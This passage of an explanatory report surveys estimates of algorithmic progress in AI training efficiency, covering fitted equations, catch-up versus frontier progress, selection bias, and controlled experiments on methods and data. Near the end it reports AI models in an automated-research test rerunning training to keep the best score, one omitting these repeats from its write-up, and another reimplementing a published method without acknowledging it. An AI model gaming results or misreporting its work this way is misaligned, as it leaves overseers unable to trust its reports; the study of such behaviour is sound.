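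The real estimate was close to this. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold fall per year (1.8 to 6.3). To choose an equation, Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by repeatedly leaving out one model and predicting its loss from the others. The ten best versions together gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Halving every 1.5 months would be a 256-fold saving per year. Several equations that predict the data about equally well therefore give very different rates.

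The equation also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large models. On that assumption, progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. No comparison in the data shows a saving as large as 10,000-fold, probably because no one in 2014 trained a language model large enough for such a saving to be observed.

Observational data give even less precise estimates for single methods. When the researchers added a term for the transformer, they estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They concluded that experiments are better suited to measuring individual innovations.

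*Rosetta Stone* fits a simpler equation to its combined benchmark scores:

C = k·log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. The researchers first estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Then they calculated b for the leading models and measured how fast it rose.

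The estimates are k = 0.168 and a rise in b of 0.297 points a year. To gain 0.297 points from compute alone, a developer would have to raise log F, the natural logarithm of compute, by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. This requires e^1.77, or roughly six, times the compute, so the estimated rate is 6-fold a year.

The estimate of k comes from only twelve models, four in each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The original Llama models give a rate of 5-fold a year, Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. *Rosetta Stone* says the reason Llama 3.1 differs so much is unknown, and keeps it in the estimate because there was no strong reason to exclude it.

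The researchers also tried other ways of separating compute from methods. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure lowered the rate for the most capable models to 2.7-fold. They expected this to be too low because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line through all of them makes compute look more useful than it is. A single regression of the same capability scores on compute and release date gave 20-fold, about seven times as high.

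Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from METR's time horizons instead. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies use more compute for experiments. They infer algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year from the growth of these quantities. The estimate assumes that experimental compute drives the discovery of new methods, which they acknowledge is contestable.

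### The published rates

Several estimates come from other kinds of data. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold compute saving in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that they re-implemented 15 open-source models, so they did not have to guess the compute from published descriptions. Epoch AI's own study of image recognition fitted an equation and found that the compute needed halved every nine months.

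Hans Gundlach calculated a rate of algorithmic progress from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The FLOP needed to reach that loss fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, with the data and model size held fixed. This is a low estimate of overall progress because the competition excludes better data, post-training and any method that only helps larger models.

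*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which combines earlier ones. It gives half the weight to a study of inference prices and divides the rest equally among three studies of training. The result is 0.92 log points a year, which is a yearly factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Saving per year | Interval or range |
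|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Re-implementing older models | 1.7× | – |
| Epoch AI, image recognition | ImageNet results | Fitted equation | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Fitted equation | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main estimate | Combined benchmark scores | Fitted equation, Llama families | 6× | 1–50× (across families) |
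| *Rosetta Stone*, regression | The same scores | Compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct | The same scores | Lines through ten bands | 10× | 2–400× (across bands) |
| Scher | Artificial Analysis scores, 2023–2025 | Lines through thresholds | 16× median, 57× average | 2–30,000× (across thresholds) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR time horizons and compute | Model of research and compute | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
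| Gundlach | NanoGPT speedrun, 2019–2026 | Fixed loss, data and model size | 1.6× | – |
| Anson Ho, February 2026 | Review of published estimates | Personal judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli, October 2026 | Four earlier estimates | Weighted average | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× (95%) |

The last column mixes different kinds of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval accounts for random variation, assuming the equation is right. The range across Llama families spans the confidence intervals of all three. The ranges across bands and thresholds show only how much the estimate changes with the choice of band or threshold. Published intervals can also change. Anson Ho now gives an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the estimate by Ho and colleagues, after a recalculation with updated data.

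Scher also gives an overall judgement of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This is twice Anson Ho's best guess, but the two intervals overlap almost entirely. Tadepalli's figure is much lower, partly because it includes a study limited to methods whose benefit does not depend on model size, which found a rate of 1.1-fold a year.

The lower rates mostly come from studies of pre-training, several of which end before reasoning models appeared. Most of the higher rates come from studies that use benchmarks and recent models, so they include some of the benefit of post-training. Progress may also have sped up. Ho and colleagues found no strong evidence of a change of pace within the period they studied, but they had too little data to rule out a modest acceleration.

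A rate of 10-fold a year is hard to believe over long periods. Anson Ho points out that nearly six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better data and from methods that save more compute in larger models.

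### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress concerns capabilities that someone has already reached, so release dates, scores and compute figures are enough to measure it.

Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the highest capability anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. Measuring it requires knowing how well last year's methods would perform with this year's compute. Usually nobody trains a model that way, because a company with this year's compute also uses this year's methods. Researchers can instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate to larger ones.

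Drawing a line through the lowest compute used to reach a capability over time can only measure catch-up progress, because the line starts after someone has first reached that capability. Fitted equations usually don't clearly separate catch-up progress from advances at the frontier. The equation from Ho and colleagues applies the same yearly saving at every level of capability, so both kinds of progress happen at the same speed by assumption.

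In reality the speeds could differ in either direction. Scher notes that followers can train on the leading model's outputs, know that the goal is achievable, and may have learned how the leader did it, all of which speeds up catch-up. On the other hand, extra compute may bring diminishing gains at the frontier. The old methods might then need an enormous amount of compute to match a modest improvement, and the compute-equivalent gain of the new methods would be very large.

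*Rosetta Stone* comes closest to comparing the rate for the most capable models with the rate for the models with the best methods (the highest b). Its estimates are 6-fold and 9-fold a year, respectively, but the uncertainty in each is much larger than the difference between them.

A government needs the catch-up rate to estimate when a small company could build something as capable as today's leading model, while estimating how far the leading company could get without more chips requires the frontier rate. Scher's 16-fold and 57-fold figures are catch-up rates, and he doesn't offer them as estimates of frontier progress.

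### Missing compute figures and distilled models

Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so the analysis omits many of the most important models. This can make progress look either faster or slower than it was.

OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level of capability earlier, and plausibly with less compute, but Scher's main analysis excludes it because there is no reliable estimate of its compute. The analysis therefore starts from Grok 3, which makes the later fall in required compute look steeper. Missing data also affects the low end of the scale. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and was the first model in the data to pass the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had almost certainly passed the lowest of these earlier with less compute, but they lacked either a score or a compute figure, so the compute trend line starts too high at those thresholds.

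Missing models at the end of the trend line, by contrast, make progress look slower. If a company trains a very efficient model but discloses no compute figure, the published record does not improve.

Distilled models raise a different problem, because most compute figures count only the final training run, not the teacher's. Anson Ho describes DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. In a table of models and compute, this looks like a saving of more than 30-fold, but it was possible only because the teacher had already been trained.

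*Rosetta Stone* left distilled models out of its main estimate in order to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. Scher included them, which is reasonable for estimating catch-up progress because developers who are catching up will use existing models to train new ones. Including them in an estimate of frontier progress would overstate the compute saving.

Excluding distilled models is difficult because companies often don't say which models they distilled. *Rosetta Stone* suggests that OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Including the known distilled models lowered the paper's main rate only from 6-fold to 5-fold, but this comparison understates the effect if some of the remaining models are also distilled and not labelled as such.

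### When some companies have better methods

In the equation from Ho and colleagues, the quality of methods depends only on the date, so two companies that train models in the same month have equally good methods. The economist Parker Whitfill objects that this is plainly untrue and that the error can bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simplifies the equation by keeping only the data term and taking logarithms:

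ln L = ln B − β·ln D − ββ′t − βε

The new term ε is the amount by which a developer's methods are better or worse than the average for that date. Researchers can't observe it, so they fit the equation without it. This biases the estimates if ε is related to the amount of training data, and it probably is, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests.

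Suppose the companies with the best methods also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the fitted equation attributes the whole effect to data, so the estimate of β is too high. The fit gives the product ββ′, which researchers divide by β to get β′, the rate of progress. Overestimating β therefore makes progress look slower than it is.

Suppose a company with better methods needs only a modest amount of data to build the leading model and uses no more, while a weaker competitor needs far more data to come close. Across the two companies, more data seems to bring little benefit, so the estimate of β is too low and progress looks faster than it is.

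Whitfill ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates to see how large the bias could be. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed companies differ.

He also offers some evidence that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold the training method fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too large. Because the rate is an exponent, applying this correction to the whole estimate would reduce the saving from 2.7-fold a year to about 1.1-fold.

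Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. One is that Ho and colleagues set the constant E to zero, so their β describes how fast the whole loss shrinks. The experiments measure how fast only the reducible part shrinks, which is bound to be faster. If limited data accounts for a tenth of the loss, cutting that part by 10% lowers the total by only 1%. But leaving out E lowers the yearly improvement ββ′ in the same proportion as β, so their ratio stays roughly the same. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to their halving times. The ninefold figure is therefore probably much too large, although the bias Whitfill describes could still be substantial.

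Anson Ho accepts the criticism and calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, because different approaches, company statements and the comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 all suggest it. This reply is only partly convincing, because Whitfill's argument applies to almost every estimate from published models, so their agreement could come from a shared bias.

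Some of the evidence avoids the problem, which is the stronger part of the reply. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented the models they compared. *Rosetta Stone* estimates the effect of compute within model families that share a recipe, so differences between companies can't distort that step. Those differences can still affect the next step, because the leading models that set the trend come from several companies.

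Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. If that isn't possible, researchers could look for events that changed how much compute a company had without changing its methods. A delayed chip delivery might be one.

### Checking a quoted rate

These figures are often quoted without their qualifications, so it helps to check first what a number covers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that efficiency has improved roughly 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing a 2024 study. This range matches the original interval from Ho and colleagues, which covers pre-training up to 2023. The statement summarizes that work fairly, but the range doesn't include the gains from reasoning models.

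Published rates of progress are also in different units. A rate of 1.2 could mean a 20% yearly saving, 1.2 natural-log units a year (3.3-fold) or 1.2 powers of ten a year (16-fold), and all three are used in this literature.

A wide range of estimates may combine different quantities. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lower end comes from pre-training over a decade and the upper end from catch-up over about two years. Catch-up is the relevant kind of progress for the paper's concern, which is that dangerous models will become trainable on small, unmonitored clusters. But a rate from two unusual years may not last. Over three years, progress of 3-fold a year would reduce a training requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Progress of 60-fold a year would reduce it to about 5 × 10¹⁹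 FLOP, which is too little to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens.

The reliability of a rate taken from a line on a graph depends on how many models are on the line and how far apart they are in time. Two models released a month apart can't support a yearly figure. If removing one model or moving the capability band slightly changes the answer several-fold, the central estimate means little. Readers can check a rate from a fitted equation by seeing whether other reasonable equations give similar answers.

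Growth rates can be multiplied only if they measure separate things. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and 3-fold in algorithmic progress. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10-fold growth in effective compute. The paper also cites an estimate of 6-fold algorithmic progress, which would double the product to 22.5 and make an eightfold difference after three years. The multiplication also assumes that algorithmic progress would continue at the same rate if compute stopped growing, which is doubtful if some methods save more in larger models.

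The conclusion may depend on where in the interval the true rate falls. Tadepalli models whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or staff. One condition is that efficiency must grow faster than the research effort behind it, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. His central estimate for efficiency growth is 2.5-fold a year, barely above that. Acceleration occurs in none of his simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

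## Measuring a method by controlled experiment

Released models differ in too many ways to show what any single method contributed. To find out, researchers train models with and without the method and keep everything else the same. This avoids most of the statistical problems of the fitted equations, but almost nobody outside the leading companies can afford to do it with large models, so in the public experiments researchers use small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones.

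### Setting up the comparison

The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a reference method and specify it completely, down to the rule that adjusts the parameters.
2. Tune the old and the new method with equal care.
3. Train both at several sizes.
4. Choose a loss that both can reach, find the least compute each needs to reach it, and divide the old method's compute by the new method's.

Both models in the comparison need the same training data, test text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Otherwise, their losses aren't comparable.

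Tuning is the step most likely to go wrong. Before every training run, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The best values differ between methods and change with model size. If researchers tune only the new method well, the old one looks worse than it is.

Gundlach and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. A well-regarded 2017 recipe for LSTMs includes dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it doesn't memorise a small dataset. Such memorisation is unlikely with plentiful web text. An LSTM they trained with the recommended dropout reached a loss of 6.5, and one without it reached 5.9. On the curve they fitted to LSTMs, closing that gap would take roughly eight times the compute. An experimenter who followed the old recipe when comparing LSTMs with transformers could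 have credited most of that difference to the transformer.

The results also depend on which methods are tested. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an experiment on methods that kept reappearing across families of models, chosen because they were more likely to be real improvements. The experimenters lacked the compute to test a full *mixture of experts*, a network split into many sub-networks, only a few of which run for each token. Limited compute can thus exclude the methods that help most in large models.

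### Why the gain can change with scale

Suppose that the reducible part of the loss follows a power law for each method. The old method has a reducible loss of aC^(−α) with compute C. The new one has bK^(−β) with compute K. They perform equally well when

aC^(−α) = bK^(−β).

Solving for K gives K = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), so the compute-equivalent gain is

C/K = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

If α = β, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale and the two methods are parallel lines on a graph with logarithmic axes. If β is larger than α, the new method's line is steeper and its gain grows with compute. For example, with α = 0.07 and β = 0.10, the exponent is 0.3, and every tenfold increase in C doubles the gain. The lines may also cross, so that the new method does worse than the old one in small models and better in large ones.

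C is the compute of the *old* method here. In terms of the new method's compute, K, the same gain is (a/b)^(1/α) · K^(β/α − 1), which in the example grows 2.7-fold for every tenfold increase in K. A gain quoted "at 10²² FLOP" can therefore refer to either method's compute. Forecasters usually want the gain at the new method's compute, because they know how much compute the new model used and ask how much the old method would have needed.

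Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this distinction with nanoGPT, a compact program for training language models, at two model sizes. They first sorted methods by whether they expected the benefit to depend on compute. The methods expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. The scale-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and left the larger one about level with the baseline. Two sizes are too few to fit a curve, but the change between them is in the direction the formula predicts for lines that cross.

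They also estimated the transformer's gain from the translation results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for English to French had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23 times. A comparison with a larger transformer gave a gain of about 50 times.

### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which innovations could account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' fitted equation implies.

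The researchers first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
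| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the LSTM to an early transformer, gives a predicted total gain of 21.7. When the researchers compared a modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9. They offer the analogy of a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Reverting one component of a modern network to its older version may hurt performance in a similar way, which makes that component look more important than it was.

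The size of this effect is less certain than its existence. To check it another way, the researchers built a "Retro" transformer with four components reverted to early designs. The separate ablations predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient. The fitted curves gave 1.33, but comparing individual training runs gave 2.7, much closer to the prediction. Either way, multiplying the gains from published ablations is not a reliable way to estimate the total gain.

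A gain of 7.9× is far below 22,000×. Multiplying it by generous estimates from other papers for mixture of experts (2×), better datasets (3×) and tokenizers (1.6×) gives about 76×, which is still about 290 times too low. The researchers therefore tested whether the gains grow with scale.

They trained LSTMs, Retro transformers and modern transformers with about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. For each design they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes, then fitted a rule for setting the rate by model size. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia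 introduced in 2017.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers have nearly parallel lines, so the post-2017 improvements that separate them save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM's line is clearly shallower, so its gap with the modern transformer widens as loss falls. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4.

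An LSTM must store everything it will use from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones and can process all the tokens in a training text at once. Sanderson and colleagues note that these comparisons require a lot of computation, which helps explain why the transformer's advantage appears mainly in larger models.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

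The other scale-dependent change was in how developers use a compute budget. Training compute (C) is about 6ND, where N is model size and D is the amount of training text, so a developer with more compute can increase either or both. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any increase into model size. In the form that Gundlach and colleagues use, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a developer with 100 times the compute would make the model 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times as much text.

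In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute should go to a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it. Later work traced the error in the Kaplan rule to the small models used to derive it, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model.

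Without training any models, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the error wastes. They took the DeepMind loss equation as correct, worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan, and then found the least compute that would reach the same loss with the same architecture and the better split. The ratio between the two amounts of compute first shrinks as compute grows, because the rules nearly agree in the range Kaplan's group tested, and then rises. It is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the same formula gives about 46 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

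### The extrapolated total

The researchers then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the size they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the other improvements since 2017 | 2.6× | 12% |
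| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is a share of the logarithm of the total gain. Two of the changes the researchers counted make up 88% of the total. The transformer row comes from extrapolation, the Chinchilla row from calculation, and the factor of 2 for mixture of experts from other researchers' papers.

A total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and corresponds to a 2.1-fold saving per year instead of 2.8-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The two results agree fairly well for such different methods.

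But the agreement holds only for large models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period may have been worth only about 20×, less than the 32× they expect from ten years of improving chips. A university group that trains small models has gained far less from the published advances than a company that trains large ones. It would also struggle to recognise an advance as important as the transformer, because a method that works best at large scale can look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small-scale test.

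### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical company that trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same recipe but more compute each time. They calculate how fast its algorithms would appear to improve. Measured against an LSTM, the compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. But the gain stays at 2 when the baseline is an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token.

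The zero is partly an assumption. The researchers set the gain from mixture of experts at a constant 2 because they couldn't test it at small scale and the published comparisons disagree. Sanderson and colleagues put it at about 7 and expect it to grow with compute. If they are right, the rate against an ordinary transformer would be above zero, though the company would still have invented nothing. Either way, a steady rate of progress measured against an old reference doesn't guarantee any improvement over current methods.

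This also affects how to interpret the equations fitted by Ho and colleagues and others, which model algorithmic progress as a function of time. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to time may have come from using existing methods with more compute.

In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), the research organisation Forethought takes the past influence of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail unless they also limit compute. It considers this influence only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to the future.

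### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTMs in the MIT experiment used no more than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the headline total applies to a model that used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Anson Ho of Epoch AI objects that the scale dependence might itself change with scale, so a slope measured in tiny models may not hold five orders of magnitude further up. The extrapolation is even longer for LSTMs. If an early transformer with good scaling reduces the compute needed about 1,300-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the equivalent LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around eight orders of magnitude more than any LSTM in the experiment used.

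Small errors in the exponents change the total gain a great deal when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Ho and colleagues' 22,000 falls inside that range, so the experiment can't show that their figure is too high. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponents without holding the measured loss fixed, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but many of those curves would also contradict the experiment's results. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every version, so that finding is safer than the total.

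The fits are tight, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.001 on each exponent. Those intervals only describe how well a line fits the points and don't account for the chance that better settings would have moved the points.

That chance is higher for the LSTM. The researchers tuned its learning rate separately, removed the harmful dropout and checked that one layer worked better than two. But the field has spent years learning how to scale transformers and has published very little about scaling LSTMs. Old methods have done better than expected before. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper curve, and even a slightly steeper one would remove much of the extrapolated gain.

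However, the design probably put the transformers at a disadvantage in one respect. Transformers are good at using information from far back in a text, but all the models trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which gave them little opportunity to do so.

The Chinchilla part depends on the assumption that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then stopped. For many models, nobody outside the company knows how the developer split compute between model size and training data, so the 3.7 figure is the gain the correction could have produced.

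The study also ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models and the recent growth of reinforcement learning. It includes no experiments on data. Writing in early 2026, Anson Ho points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Methods that help only with more compute can't easily explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

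### Measuring again at the current scale

Most of the distortion comes from keeping one reference method for many years. Tom Davidson argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) that AI companies probably don't do this. Like Tadepalli, he is asking whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips. If scale-dependent methods inflate the measured growth in efficiency, such an acceleration looks more likely than it is.

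Davidson uses invented numbers to show how large the error might be. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

Part of that gain exists only because compute tripled. To exclude it, the company would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5. The usual calculation is slightly too high for Davidson's purpose.

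The exponents from the MIT experiment allow a harsher test, in which a company makes a discovery as scale-dependent as the move from the LSTM to the modern transformer. Tripling compute would then inflate the measured gain by a factor of about 1.5, whereas a rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP would inflate it by a factor of nearly 90. Once the new method becomes the reference for the next measurement, later growth in compute no longer adds to its score. Measuring every few months would reduce the error further, because compute would grow less between measurements.

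This is a good answer for a company that measures progress that way, but Davidson is only guessing that companies do. He suspects that the calculation with growing compute lies behind rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains, and asks companies to publish both versions. His reply also doesn't help with long historical series such as the 22,000-fold estimate. And the growing-compute figure is better for forecasting next year's models, which will use more compute, because it includes the benefit that new methods get from the increase.

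### Scoring methods that AI systems invent

A different kind of controlled experiment leaves compute-equivalent gains aside and uses a known human method as the yardstick. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 to test whether AI models could invent a training method themselves. The score is

(new method − baseline) / (human method − baseline).

If the baseline scores 40 on the test tasks and the human method scores 60, a new method that scores 43 has achieved 15% of the human method's gain over the baseline.

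*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check usually uses only whether each attempt succeeded, so the model learns nothing until its first success. SDPO also uses richer feedback, such as the error message from a failed program. After the model attempts a problem, it predicts each token of the attempt again with the feedback in its context. These predictions are better, and training moves the model towards making them without the feedback. This resembles distillation, except that the model acts as its own teacher and needs no stronger one.

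*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Their task was to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong baseline. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

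Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from one run to the next, so anyone who keeps the best of several will see an improvement even if the method does nothing. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Human researchers can make the same mistake, and the remedy for both is to fix the number of runs in advance and treat the baseline identically.

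The AI company Prime Intellect has used a similar measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Its baseline took 3,290 training steps and the human record was 2,600, so an agent that got down to 2,945 would have closed half the gap. Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The score therefore measures research skill more than invention, since an agent can evidently close much of a gap in performance by combining known techniques well.

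Epoch AI's test, too, is narrow because it uses only one human method on one task for comparison, and it can't show whether a method would still help in a much larger model. It also loses its value once the method appears in models' training data. Owen and Bye report that GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partially reimplementing SDPO without acknowledging it, but still failed to match the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

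## Separating new methods from data, engineering and cheaper inference

Researchers can divide a gain between training methods and data by training models using the different combinations of old and new methods with old and new data. Patel and Han did this for pre-training in September 2026.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the parameters' starting values and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered scrape of the web.

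All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. At each compute budget, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the researchers varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

At the largest budget, the newest data reached the 2019 score with 12.0 times less compute, and the newest recipe reached it with 3.7 times less. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large. Because these savings compound, counting halvings is more informative. The data halved the required compute about 3.6 times and the recipes about 1.9 times, so data contributed roughly two thirds of the combined gain.

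A forecaster shouldn't multiply the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7, because their product overstates the saving from making both upgrades at once. The product is 44, but upgrading both saved only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The researchers also tried all 49 pairings of a recipe with a dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, which suggests that neither improvement depends much on the other. One possible reason for the smaller combined saving is that a model with both upgrades matches the 2019 score at a much smaller size, where each upgrade may help less. The MIT ablations also found separate gains that multiplied to more than the direct comparison.

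The benchmark scores are noisy. Patel and Han trained at least three models for each point on their scaling curves, but only one for each of the 49 pairings. Their one-standard-deviation intervals run from about 9-fold to 15-fold for data and 2.8-fold to 4.6-fold for recipes. They expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger because they tuned little besides the peak learning rate. Newer recipes and datasets also did not always do better than older ones. The NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at every budget except the largest, where it did worse. A dataset called the Pile did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and computer code are little help on questions in ordinary English. Different data might well have done better on a coding benchmark.

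The largest of these models used about 50 million times less compute than Grok 4. Patel and Han think that data quality may matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using a bigger dataset of lower average quality.

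Scale could also increase the advantage of the newer data. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText is just large enough. At 10²¹ FLOP the rule requires 58 billion tokens, and a developer with only the 2019 data would have to go through it more than six times. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger. It also leaves out synthetic data and text that companies pay experts to write, since most of its datasets are selections from the same public web crawl.

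### Millidge's argument about data

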